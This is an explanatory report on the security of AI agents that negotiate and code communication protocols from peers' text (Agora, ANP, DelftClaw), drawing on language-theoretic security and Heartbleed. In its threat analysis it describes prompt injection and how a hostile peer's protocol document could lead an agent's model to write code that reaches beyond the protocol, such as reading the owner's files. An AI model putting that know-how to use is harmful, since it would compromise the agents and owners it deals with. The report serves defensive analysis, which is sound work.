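# Security risks when AI agents learn communication protocols from untrusted peers

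## How an agent learns a protocol from another agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do and acts through tools, code or messages. A chatbot asked to plan a trip returns a plan in text. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent can also check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. To do that, it has to interact with the railway's and the hotel's systems, some of which are now agents too.

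Programs need a protocol to exchange messages. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026) defines an open protocol as "a shared language used by multiple software projects". According to IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?*, a protocol fixes the syntax, structure and order of the messages and the role that each side plays. Normally, people at one organisation write and publish the protocol, and programmers at every company that wants to use it write code to match. Two well-known protocols for agents were developed this way: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents with tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025.

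*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2024) proposed that agents set up protocols without human involvement. One agent sends another a written description of a protocol, and the second agent turns it into working code and starts to use it. This makes it easy to connect systems whose owners have never met. It also means that an agent runs code based on a stranger's text, which is a security problem if the stranger is hostile.

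### Specifications, parsers and hashes

A protocol's specification is a written description of its messages, their format and what each side must do. Code that follows a specification needs a parser, which turns incoming bytes or text into a structure the program can act on. For instance, a weather program's parser finds the characters "11" in a message and stores them as the number eleven under "temperature". The protocol's grammar is the exact set of rules for which messages are valid and what structure each one has. A routine is code that an agent writes from a specification so that it can handle messages without calling the language model each time.

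A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a document. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash, and changing even one comma gives a different hash. This makes the hash a convenient name for the document, because two strangers can compute the same name for the same text without a central registry.

A language model reads its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction that somebody has placed in the material. This is called prompt injection. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of an email assistant that receives a message containing instructions for it. He groups prompt injection with older attacks that get a computer to treat data as instructions, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker mixes commands into database entries.

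Nobody has a fix for prompt injection equivalent to the ones programmers use against SQL injection. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. The agency believes the problem may never be fully mitigated, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Later reports are consistent with this view. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. In November, Zorz (2026) described research in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

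### A weather forecast, from conversation to code

Agora, the design from Marro's team, is a meta protocol, meaning a small set of fixed rules by which agents propose, identify and use other protocols. Marro recalled in an interview, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, that the idea came to him while he was testing ways to make communication between agents cheaper. He realised that the simplest way was to let the agents find the best approach on their own.

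Agora is meant to avoid a three-way trade-off between the range of requests agents can handle, the running cost, and the programming effort. Natural language can carry almost any request, but calling a language model for every message is expensive. A conventional interface costs little to run, but someone has to program it, and it covers only what its designers foresaw. Agora agents use human-written code for the most common exchanges where such code exists, their own routines for less common ones, and natural language for rare requests and for anything that goes wrong.

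Marro and colleagues illustrate the process with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice manages bookings for a guided-tour service in London and warns customers when it expects heavy rain. Bob provides forecasts from a database. They start with no shared protocol, so Alice's language model writes a question in English about the London forecast for 27 September 2024. Bob's model reads the question, looks up the answer and replies in English that it will be rainy and 11 degrees Celsius, with 12 millimetres of precipitation. The exchange succeeds, but both agents must call their language models every time they communicate this way.

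As the costs mount, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol, finds none and opens a negotiation. The transcript is short. Alice proposes JSON, a common text format that stores data in named fields, and suggests which fields each message should have. Bob answers with a fuller draft that settles the layout of the date, the units and the permitted words for the weather, and adds an example. Alice accepts the draft, puts a name and a one-line description at the top, and issues the final version:

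| Message | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | date | text, in the order year, month, day |
| Request | location | text |
| Reply | temperature | a number, in degrees Celsius |
| Reply | precipitation | a number, in millimetres |
| Reply | weatherCondition | "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy" |

One worked example, a request about New York and its reply, appears below the fields. There is no rule for how to write a location or what to reply when Bob has no data on it.

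Agora's term for such a specification is "protocol document". It is plain text, independent of any programming language, and should contain everything an agent needs to support the protocol. Most existing internet standards would qualify unchanged. Alice and Bob's document is titled "Weather Forecast Query Protocol", but other documents could have the same title, so agents refer to it by its hash.

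From then on, each of Alice's requests contains the hash of the protocol, a body with the request in the agreed format, and a list of addresses from which Bob can download the protocol document. In a natural-language message, the hash and the list are empty. If Bob has a routine for the hash, the routine answers and no language model runs. If Bob has the document but no routine, its language model can answer using the document, and after enough such requests it becomes worthwhile for the model to write a routine. If the hash is new to Bob, Bob downloads the document from one of Alice's addresses or another repository, checks that it matches the hash, and keeps a copy. Bob may also refuse the request by replying with the status "rejected".

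In the example, each agent writes a routine for its own side. If Bob later becomes unavailable, Alice can use the same document with a different weather agent, which may run on another model and have another kind of database.

### What the agents save

Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043 in fees to the model providers, while an average exchange in natural language cost $0.020. If a routine costs almost nothing to run, each use saves about $0.020, and the agents recover the initial $0.043 by the third use.

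A larger demonstration ran 1,000 queries through 100 agents. Of these, 85 were assistants that sent requests and 15 were servers that did tasks such as booking rooms, calling taxis and taking food orders, often using simplified stand-ins for the real tools. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges with the same server about the same kind of task, and opened a negotiation after five if it hadn't found one. A server asked for a negotiation after ten natural-language exchanges across all agents. The run cost $7.67, while handling the same queries only in natural language cost $36.23, nearly five times as much, and the gap was still widening when the run ended.

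Natural-language messages made up 54 per cent of the $7.67. Checking whether an existing protocol would do took 22 per cent, writing routines 17 per cent and negotiation only 6 per cent, because one negotiated document can serve many agents. None of the money went on security. If the agents had spent as much on checking their routines as on writing them, the total would have risen by about $1.30, to roughly $9, still a quarter of the cost of using only natural language. The savings could therefore pay for many precautions where traffic is heavy, but very few for a protocol that two agents use four or five times.

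The prices are from 2024, for models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the ratio is more useful than the dollar amounts. A cheaper protocol is also not necessarily faster. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent protocols on the same tasks with the same models and prompts. With a queue of 1,000 requests, Agora averaged 13.14 seconds per request, while the fastest protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, averaged 9.66 seconds.

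### The receiver's eight steps

Alice and Bob deal with each other in good faith, but the security question is about a peer, meaning another agent that is run by someone else and that the receiver has no prior reason to trust. An agent goes through eight steps when it takes in a specification from a peer, and seven of them come directly from Agora. In this list, trusting something means depending on it without having checked it.

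1. *Fetch.* The receiver downloads the document, often from an address that the sender supplied. It trusts that contacting the address is harmless. One document can also refer to others by their hashes, so a single fetch may lead to several more.

2. *Check identity.* The receiver computes the hash of what it has downloaded and compares it with the hash in the message. A match indicates that the storage server delivered the text the sender named. Who wrote the text, and whether it is any good, the receiver still takes on trust. (Agora uses the SHA1 function, which cryptographers no longer recommend for security, so even the match is weaker evidence than it could be.)

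3. *Read.* The language model reads the document to find out what the protocol is for and whether the receiver can support it. The receiver trusts that the description is accurate and that the text holds no instructions aimed at the model. In the 100-agent demonstration documents could carry a name and short description to help agents choose quickly, which means choosing by a label that a stranger may have written.

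4. *Write code.* The model writes a routine. This is more than a parser: Bob's routine has to query Bob's database, or it would have nothing to send back. PyPI's *agora-protocol* page, which distributes a Python library for Agora that is still in open beta, has a similar example, in which the programmer hands the receiving agent a database function as a tool. The receiver trusts that its model has understood the specification as the sender meant it, and that nothing in the wording has led the model to write code that does more than the protocol requires.

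5. *Test.* This is the step that Agora lacks. Marro and colleagues go from writing a routine to using it and describe no test in between. A receiver that wanted one could start from the test vectors, worked examples that pair an input with the output a correct routine must give. The weather document's single example would not take Bob far. Its reply gives 22.5 degrees for New York, a figure that depends on what is in the database, so the example can confirm the form of a reply and nothing else. A receiver that tests only with the sender's examples also trusts the sender to have chosen revealing ones.

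6. *Run.* The routine now handles messages with no language model looking on. The receiver trusts it to behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Agora's rules put no limits on what a routine may reach while it runs.

7. *Fall back.* If the routine fails, the agents return to natural language. The receiver trusts that the failure was an accident and that conversation, with its exposure to prompt injection, is a safe place to return to.

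8. *Pass on.* The receiver may share the document with others. In the demonstration the agents could read documents from three databases and submit new ones, and after every ten queries one of the databases passed its documents to its neighbours. An agent that picks up a document in this way may never have had contact with the author, and trusts that someone earlier in the chain looked at it properly.

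In the second step, the receiver checks the protocol document against its hash. This protects against a third party who alters the document in storage, but not against a hostile sender, who supplies both the hash and the document. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), which compares Agora with MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol, lists among Agora's weaknesses that it does not enforce the integrity of protocol documents. Taken literally, that is too strong, given the hash check. The paper's other criticisms are better supported. Agents in Agora declare their own identities, no signature ties a document to an author, and an agent may go on accepting the hash of an outdated document. The paper rates several of these risks as high, based on expert judgement of the published designs on a three-level scale, not on attacks against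 running agents.

### When the sender writes the receiver's code

The threat is that the receiver makes its own code from text the sender wrote. Even in the friendly weather example, Alice wrote its routine from a text that was mostly Bob's. Bob's draft contained every field definition and the worked example, and Alice repeated them almost word for word in the final version. An agent that downloads a finished document contributes nothing to the text.

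Bob would have less control over a fixed program. If the tour company had hired a programmer to write a small client for Bob's service, the programmer would have decided what the client accepts, what it does with a reply and which of the company's systems it can touch, all before Bob sent anything. A dishonest Bob could still report sunshine on a wet day, or send malformed replies in the hope of hitting a bug in the parser. Both are real dangers, and attackers have long exploited parser bugs. But Bob could only choose inputs for a program that someone else had designed. With a learned protocol, Bob also influences the program itself, including which inputs count as valid, what the fields mean and what happens when there is an error.

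An agent that talks to a peer in natural language exposes its model to the peer's text in every message. Once Alice has a routine, a reply consists of two numbers and one of four words. If the routine rejects everything else, a hostile forecaster has far less room to manipulate Alice than it would with a paragraph of English. The model is instead exposed when it reads the specification and writes the code. This happens once, but the resulting code runs every time a message arrives.

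Marro has acknowledged the general problem. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025), which argues for letting agents connect services of every kind, discusses a security-first view on which powerful agents "resemble unsupervised code execution". One response would be to limit agents to narrow tasks that a human has approved. Marro and Torr reject this because it would give up most of the benefit, and instead propose signed permissions, isolation and continuous monitoring.

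The original Agora paper does not discuss these risks. Its one use case with "security" in the title is about keeping the internals of an agent's database private. Anbiaee and colleagues observe that the design assumes cooperative agents and defines no threat model. All 100 agents in the demonstration were there to complete their tasks. Du and colleagues also do not claim that their benchmark covers adversarial conditions. The savings therefore come from networks in which no agent was trying to cheat. Marro's later research, as Marro describes it, concerns agents that do not trust each other and has them write their agreements as programs on a blockchain so that neither side can back out.

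## The case for letting agents agree on their own protocols

An agent that uses only protocols written by people can avoid running code based on a stranger's text. The designers of Agora, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and a newer system called DelftClaw think this restriction would hold agents back. They argue that no single message format suits every exchange, and that protocols people write and install change too slowly.

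### Why one format is not enough

According to Marro and colleagues, no single format can be the most versatile, efficient and portable at once. A portable format is one that many agents can support with little programming. They call this trade-off, which Agora is designed to address, the "Agent Communication Trilemma".

Two agents that discuss the weather need shared concepts, such as what counts as overcast and what a degree Celsius is, and a common way to write them down. Both must know, for example, that the field "temperature" is in Celsius and refers to central London. With a conventional format, a programmer has to build all this into each agent, and the work grows with the number of subjects they discuss.

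Existing formats compromise in different ways. Developers can easily support the Open Banking standard because it uses a small set of familiar concepts, but it only covers banking. Agents built for the Semantic Web, a project to make web data readable by machines, can exchange statements about almost anything, but developers have to program them for each vocabulary. An agent can't use the statement that the temperature is 38°C if it has no code for "temperature" or "Celsius". Natural language needs no such programming because a language model already has the concepts, but it is expensive and ambiguous. If a peer requests a temperature in Fahrenheit and the agent's tool returns Celsius, the model has to detect the difference.

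These examples make the trilemma plausible but don't prove it. They are also slightly inconsistent, because Marro and colleagues first describe the Semantic Web's format as versatile but laborious, and later list it as the portable option. They accept that better hardware and engineering will make language models cheaper to run, but expect a model to still cost far more than a conventional interface.

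Agora avoids the trilemma by letting agents change formats as their traffic grows, and a human only has to tell each agent which tools it has. In the 100-agent demonstration, an assistant ordered food from a restaurant's agent, which requested a driver from a delivery agent, which checked the roads with a traffic agent. The experimenters had told these agents whom they could contact, but not how to communicate or what information they would need.

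Agents can also use a negotiated document to settle what their words mean. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of "switch", which could mean a network device, an electrical component or a change of strategy. A program can confirm that a message containing the word has valid syntax, but under current protocols the agents still have to guess the meaning or spend time asking.

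### How many protocols work this way

Run-time negotiation is still unusual. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols, selected in July 2025, that had a working implementation and showed signs of active maintenance. Only Agora and ANP let agents negotiate a message format at run time. Five others, including MCP and A2A, offer several formats that their designers fixed in advance, and the remaining two have a single format.

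Sander and colleagues see a trend towards flexible formats and call negotiation a central component of protocols between agents. Their own count offers little support for this, since seven of the nine protocols connect agents to each other and only two of those seven negotiate. They also say Agora is not ready for production. Its package on PyPI dates from January 2025 and has about two downloads a week.

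The idea persists in the Agent Transfer Protocol, a June 2026 draft at the IETF, the body that develops most internet standards. The protocol fixes eighteen basic methods and lets an agent and a server negotiate additional ones in a single round trip. This form of negotiation is more constrained because a companion specification governs it and includes a curated catalogue of methods.

Using the trilemma, Sander and colleagues classify MCP as efficient and portable, and Agora and ANP as versatile. They write that negotiation severely reduces efficiency, but they do not measure the effect. In Marro's demonstration, where agents reused each other's documents, negotiation was the smallest cost. The criticism is fairer for two agents that deal with each other only once. Sander and colleagues expect several protocols to coexist in layers, with fixed formats for finding services and using tools,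 and negotiated formats for long, complex exchanges between agents.

### Replacing a protocol with a message

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, starts from how long it takes to replace a protocol. Internet engineers standardised IPv6 in 1998 to succeed IPv4, which dates from 1981, but much of the internet still runs IPv4. Emilov's explanation is that every machine on a network has its own copy of the code, so an upgrade means writing and installing new code on all of them. But network operators also gain little from switching before others do, and faster coding would not change that.

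Emilov's alternative comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who imagined a "universal constructor", a machine that reads the description of another machine and builds it, so that changing the description changes what gets built. Agents with language models can apply the same idea to protocols. One agent sends out a new protocol description, and every agent that receives it writes new code to match. Emilov hopes that sending a message this way can replace a migration that would take years.

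Emilov has in mind agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer and keeps working while the owner is away. These agents meet directly, with no shared platform to keep a list of approved protocols or certify code. A standards committee could not keep up if they needed new protocols every day. That need is a forecast, and Agora's two downloads a week do not yet support it.

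### Negotiation in the Agent Network Protocol

ANP comes from an open-source community that wants any agent to be able to connect with any other. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, cite Agora and make a similar case, adding that protocols designed by engineers are slow to update. Their solution is a "meta-protocol layer", in which agents negotiate a protocol and generate the code for it. If Alice wants something from Bob, the process is as follows:

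1. *Request.* Alice describes in natural language what it needs, what input it will provide and what output it expects. It also proposes candidate protocols, which usually cover the transport, the data format and how to process the data.

2. *Counter-proposals.* Bob's model compares the request with Bob's own capabilities. Bob can accept, refuse because it is unable to help, or propose a different protocol. The agents continue until they agree or the negotiation fails.

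3. *Code generation.* Each agent generates code for its side of the agreed protocol and deploys it.

4. *Joint testing.* The agents negotiate some test data and use it to debug both the protocol and the code.

5. *Live use.* Once the tests are complete, the agents exchange real messages through the generated code. If their requirements change, they go through the whole process again.

Joint testing, which Agora lacks, can catch an honest misunderstanding, for example if Alice puts the month first in a date and Bob puts the day first. It is much weaker against a hostile peer, because the peer helps choose the test data. The agents have also deployed their code by the time the tests begin.

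Chang and colleagues admit that negotiation takes a long time and depends on how well the models write code. The second problem has shrunk, since even a small model wrote working code for all four of the fixed protocols in Emilov's experiments in June 2026. Because negotiating for every exchange would be very expensive, Chang and colleagues want agents to save their agreements, reuse them and share them. They leave open why an agent would bother to share, and how agents would settle on one protocol among many.

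The idea has also reached the W3C, the web's main standards body. A white paper from its AI Agent Protocol Community Group describes agents that would negotiate in natural language and divide up tasks "without preset interfaces". The group published its first draft of a protocol in August 2025 (W3C, 2025).

### DelftClaw's eight sections and four steps

A DelftClaw protocol is a document in Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. Every document follows the same eight-section plan. The shortest example in the thesis is a protocol called echo, in which one agent sends some text and the other returns it with an exclamation mark:

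| Section | Content | In the echo protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and description | "echo", version 1.0.0 |
| Messages | Fields, encoding and what to do on receipt | A request and a response |
| Runtime state | What the agent stores between messages | A list of responses received |
| Constants (optional) | Fixed values | None |
| Tasks (optional) | Jobs to repeat at intervals | None |
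| Errors | How to handle faulty messages | Drop a malformed message |
| Dependencies | Anything else the protocol requires | None |
| Test vectors | Worked examples | Four |

An agent that receives such a document goes through four steps before using the protocol:

1. It checks that all the required sections are there.

2. It puts the text into a standard form, so that differences in spacing and the like do not matter, and computes the protocol's name from the result.

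3. It asks a language model to turn the document into code. The code may use only a small part of the programming language, with no access to files, the network or other processes.

4. It runs the test vectors on the code and adopts the protocol only if every output is correct.

If any test fails, the agent throws the code away and communicates in plain messages instead.

One of echo's test vectors requires the agent to encode a request with the text "hi" as four bytes, two for the length and one for each letter. All four vectors check this kind of encoding. The instruction to add an exclamation mark appears only in the prose, so code that omits it could still pass.

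DelftClaw, like Agora, names a protocol by the hash of its document, but in DelftClaw the name also identifies the community of agents that use the protocol. An agent that wants to change the protocol sends out an amended document, which has a new name because the text is different. The others can fetch it over the channel they already share, check the text against the name and build the new version without anyone installing anything by hand.

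### Five properties and six protocols

Emilov bases the design on five properties that a channel for such agents should have, three of which earlier software did not need.

First, a specification should contain its own tests. Normally, a programmer can run separate tests on a finished program before releasing it. Here the code does not exist until the agent needs it, and no authority is available to certify it. Second, the channel should limit what generated code can do before the code runs, because a peer's message has become a program. Third, any member should be able to work out who belongs to a community and what its members hold in common, without relying on one party to keep the keys or the records. Otherwise, an agent might have to stop and wait when its owner is offline.

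Peer-to-peer systems such as BitTorrent already let computers connect without a central service and identify content by its hash. Emilov applies both ideas to agents, which would connect directly and could fetch protocols by hash over the same channel. The reason is scale, since an agent may constantly encounter new peers and protocols, while a BitTorrent user joins a few long-lived groups.

Emilov then compares six existing protocols with this list: Agora, ANP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), and two secure messaging protocols, MLS and DIDComm.

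| Property | MLS | DIDComm, A2A and ACP | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests inside the specification | Not applicable | Not applicable | Partial | Absent |
| Limits on generated code | Not applicable | Not applicable | Absent | Absent |
| Membership without a custodian | Partial | Absent | Not in full | Not in full |
| Direct connection | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Protocols fetched by hash | Absent | Absent | Full | Partial |

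"Not applicable" means the protocol never generates code. Emilov formally scores these cases as absent, but explains that no safeguard is missing. Agora gets partial credit for tests because its documents can contain examples but don't have to.

ANP's score for tests is harsh. Its agents test their code together before live use, but these tests do not count because they are not in the specification. Emilov also scored the protocols alone, using a list that DelftClaw was built to satisfy. Emilov published the quotations behind each score to make the scores easier to check. Emilov also acknowledges in the thesis that MLS and DIDComm are better at the traditional tasks of secure messaging, such as protecting past messages if someone steals a key.

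Neither Agora nor ANP limits what generated code can do, which is the most important result for a receiver. Agora's rules set no such limits, and Chang and colleagues go from generating code to deploying it without mentioning isolation. A blog post by Jevvel Labs describes ANP's generated code as running in a secure sandbox, but the white paper does not require one. A careful developer can add a sandbox to either system.

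Little seems to have changed since then. Agora's library has not been updated since January 2025, and the W3C group's white paper develops ANP's ideas on identity and human approval but adds no limits on generated code.

### What protects the receiver

ANP protects agents mainly by verifying identity. Under its "principle of least trust", agents should not fully trust anyone by default. They should authenticate and authorise every interaction, and grant only the permissions that the task requires. Each agent has an identifier that leads to an online document containing its public key. The agent signs its first request, and the receiver uses the key to check the signature. Two agents can do this without accounts at the same company, much as Gmail and Outlook users can email each other.

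Before an agent transfers money or discloses private information, its owner must also confirm the action, for example with a fingerprint, which unlocks a separate key. A peer that has fooled the agent would therefore still need the owner's confirmation. However, Chang and colleagues do not include adopting a new protocol in their examples of high-risk operations, so an agent could apparently start running new code without asking anyone.

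A valid signature also doesn't show what a peer intends. Anyone with a web domain can host an identity document. The W3C group considers this an advantage because new platforms can join without first making agreements with existing ones, but hostile peers can join just as easily. The signature does give the receiver a name to block or complain about afterwards, which is useful if the harm is small or the peer cares about its reputation.

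Anbiaee and colleagues found no rigorous security assessment of ANP and no experiments testing it under attack. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a draft by members of the ANP community, three Chinese telecoms companies and Huawei, applies ANP in a less open setting, to agents "within the trust domain". This avoids much of the risk of dealing with unknown agents, but also gives up much of the benefit.

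DelftClaw relies less on knowing the sender. An agent can accept a document from anyone if the text matches the hash it asked for, but this works only if nobody can produce two documents with the same hash. The prototype uses SHA-1, as Agora does, although researchers have already produced two documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Emilov chose it because IPv8, the networking software the prototype runs on, requires identifiers of exactly the length of a SHA-1 hash. He says a real deployment must move to a stronger function such as SHA-256.

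Membership is another weak point, because an agent joins a community by making a small donation on a test payment network, where the money is free. One attacker could therefore join under any number of identities, a problem Emilov leaves to future work. The prototype is also less decentralised than the design, since a central program gives every agent the same information about the network at the start.

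The test vectors mainly protect against mistakes by the receiver's own model. Emilov calls them "the only check available" when no authority can vouch for the code. They give much less protection against a hostile sender, who also writes the tests.

DelftClaw's best protection is therefore the restricted code, which does not depend on the sender's honesty. If a document misled the model into writing code to read the owner's files, that code should be unable to do so. Emilov says that the thesis "argued for but did not attack" this protection. The experiments tested the generated code with awkward messages but never tried to break out of the restrictions.

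## Parser bugs and the case for inputs that can be fully checked

DelftClaw limits what an agent's generated code can reach, while language-theoretic security (LangSec) applies earlier, to the messages the code accepts. LangSec researchers treat every input format as a formal language, which is a precisely defined set of strings. They want programs to check each input completely against its format's definition before using it.

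In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue that some formats keep producing security bugs, however many programmers fix, because they require checks that no program can carry out. If they are right, a receiver should consider what kind of format a peer proposes, as well as who the peer is.

### Five classes of format

The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars by how powerful a machine has to be to check a string against them. LangSec uses five classes, and each one includes all the simpler formats listed above it:

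| Class | What the checker needs | Example of a rule | Can a program always tell whether an input is valid? | Can a program always tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount of memory | A date is four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | A stack | Every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket | Yes | Yes |
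| Context-free | A stack and the ability to guess | The text reads the same forwards and backwards | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Working space in proportion to the input | A number comes first, then exactly that many characters | Yes, but it can be very slow | No |
| Unrestricted | Unlimited memory | The text is a program that eventually stops | No | No |

A stack is a pile of notes from which the checker can take only the top one. To check brackets, the checker adds a note for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. Checking that a text reads the same in both directions is harder, because a checker reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

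A question is decidable if some program always finishes and answers it correctly in every case. No such program can exist for an undecidable question, although people may still settle particular cases.

The last column of the table matters when two agents write their own parsers from one document, because each should be able to check that the other accepts the same messages. LangSec recommends staying within the deterministic context-free class, the largest of the five in which a program can always perform this check. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026), which describes a language for agents that follows LangSec's principles, explains that the regular class is too small because agents put messages inside other messages, and a regular format can't express nesting of unlimited depth. JSON can stay within the recommended class if the fields don't depend on each other in complicated ways.

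A context-free format can be unambiguous without being deterministic. Palindromes, which read the same in both directions, have an unambiguous grammar, but a checker reading one from left to right can't identify the middle when it gets there. Sassaman and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that every unambiguous context-free grammar is deterministic.

The theory is also weaker in practice than the table suggests. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues admit that the general method for comparing two deterministic parsers is hardly practical for software developers. They recommend generating parsers directly from the grammar instead, so that the people who write the generator have to prove correctness. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every parser, but a careful team can still prove that one particular parser is correct, so Sassaman and colleagues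 go too far when they suggest that undecidability makes it hopeless to secure a complex format.

### Weird machines and scattered checks

Every message makes the receiver compute something, even if only whether to reject it. Programmers write the code that runs after this check on the assumption that any message that passes is valid. If an invalid message passes, the program can enter states that nobody planned for, and an attacker can design a message that steers the program from one of these states to the next. The message then acts as a program that runs on the unplanned states, which LangSec researchers collectively call a "weird machine".

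This is more likely in a program that mixes checking with processing. Such a program reads part of a message, checks some of it, and acts on it before reading the next part. By the time it finds an error, it has already acted on some of the bad input. LangSec calls this a "shotgun parser" because the programmer scatters checks through the code and hopes that one of them catches the bad input. The alternative is the LangSec slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing!", which means checking the whole input before acting on any of it.

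Scattered checks are also hard to review. Momot and colleagues describe a parser in the web server Nginx with 272 single-character cases spread over 57 branching statements. One bug there went unnoticed for more than ten years, even though programmers had thoroughly understood a very similar bug in the Apache web server in 2002.

Momot and colleagues list seven weaknesses and suggest how to avoid them:

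| Weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Checks scattered through the program | Finish checking before any other code uses the input |
| Input code with more power than it needs | Limit it to reading and checking |
| A format beyond the deterministic context-free class | Choose a simpler format |
| Programs that interpret the format differently | Write a clear specification |
| An incomplete specification | Define the meaning, content, length and place of every field |
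| One field with several uses | Add another field |
| Processing of invalid input | Reject the input without trying to correct it |

Alice and Bob's weather document is incomplete by this standard, since it has no rule for how to write a location.

Momot and colleagues tested the list against 47 security bugs, dating from January 2015 to June 2016, in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. They estimate that avoiding the seven weaknesses would have prevented 35 of the bugs, or 74.5 per cent. Scattered checks accounted for 13 and the processing of invalid input for 11. Most of the 12 bugs that LangSec could not have prevented involved cryptography or operations running at the same time.

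People who were promoting the list made these judgements about a single library. They attributed none of the 47 bugs to a format beyond the deterministic context-free class. The survey is therefore good evidence for checking all input first, but it provides no evidence for LangSec's more distinctive advice about which class of format to use.

Momot and colleagues support that advice with individual cases, including The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Ethereum's contracts can express any computation. The network charges for each operation, but this didn't limit how complicated a contract's behaviour could be. In 2016 somebody stole a large part of the fund by exploiting recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself. A learned protocol resembles an Ethereum contract in that a stranger's text determines what code runs. Limiting its running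 time or cost would not be enough to make it safe.

### Heartbleed

The best-known bug of this kind is Heartbleed, which OpenSSL (2014) disclosed in an advisory on 7 April that year. It was in a feature called heartbeat, which lets two computers confirm that their connection is still working. One sends a short message and the other returns the message's content. The message consists of a type (one byte), the length of the content (two bytes), the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding.

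OpenSSL's code copied the stated number of bytes into the reply without checking that number against the actual size of the message. If the stated length was too large, the code also copied whatever came after the message in memory. According to the advisory, this could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to the other side.

Henson's repair added two checks before the copying. The type, the length field and the minimum padding take up 19 bytes, so the program now discards any message shorter than that. It then adds the stated length to 19 and discards the message if the total is more than the number of bytes received. A message that claims five bytes of content, for example, must be at least 24 bytes long. A comment beside the second check cites section 4 of the heartbeat standard, so the rule already existed and OpenSSL had failed to enforce it.

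Momot and colleagues count Heartbleed as a case of processing invalid input. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) had already warned about length fields in general, because a wrong length makes a program misread everything after it, and advised designers to use formats without them. LangSec researchers don't fully agree on this. Momot and colleagues recommend a standard notation for grammars partly because it can represent length fields easily.

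The format's grammar class is not much of a guide here to how hard the input is to check. Length fields belong to the context-sensitive class, but the missing check was only one addition and one comparison. A two-byte length also allows only a finite number of messages, so even a regular grammar could list them all. A programming language that prevents reads past the end of a message would also have stopped the leak, without any grammar theory. It would not have prevented every bug in this section, because a program written in any language can misjudge its input.

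Like heartbeat messages, messages in DelftClaw's echo protocol contain a length and some text for the other agent to return. The protocol's test vectors cover only valid messages, so a routine that never compared the length with the text could pass. A specification for such a protocol should include at least one test vector with a wrong length, which the routine must reject.

### The dispute over liberal receivers

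Programmers who let their software process invalid input are often following well-regarded advice. In the 1981 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel told them to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law.

*The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) explains why the principle was popular. Experience with the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, had shown how hard it was to get separately written programs to communicate. Two engineers could follow the same ambiguous specification and produce programs that didn't work together. Programs had the best chance of communicating if senders kept to the narrowest reading of the specification and receivers allowed the widest.

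Allman, who wrote the mail program Sendmail, adds that tolerance lets designers extend a protocol. Suppose a message has a spare field that should contain zero. If existing receivers ignore the field, designers can give it a meaning in a later version without breaking older programs. That version would be almost impossible to introduce if every receiver rejected messages with any other value in the field.

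Some receivers also have no alternative to accepting malformed input. *Postel's Law again* (Rosenthal, 2017) defends liberal acceptance for digital preservation, where an archive has to take old material as it finds it. An archive can't expect to receive a corrected copy of a web page from 1998.

Tolerating faulty input hides mistakes. Web browsers accept pages with missing closing tags, so people kept leaving them out, and the faulty form became a standard in practice. Allman also argues that a program that checks digital certificates should probably reject one with illegal characters, because they may be a sign of an attack. A liberal program might just skip them. He concludes that people should apply the robustness principle in moderation.

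Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus propose the rule "Be definite about what you accept." They present it as a correction to how people read Postel, since an early version of his advice asked receivers to overlook technical errors only where the meaning was still clear. For instance, a receiver can safely tolerate an unknown error code in a fixed-size field because the code doesn't change how the receiver reads the rest of the message. A 1989 internet standard that repeats Postel's principle also tells programmers to assume that the network is full of malicious senders.

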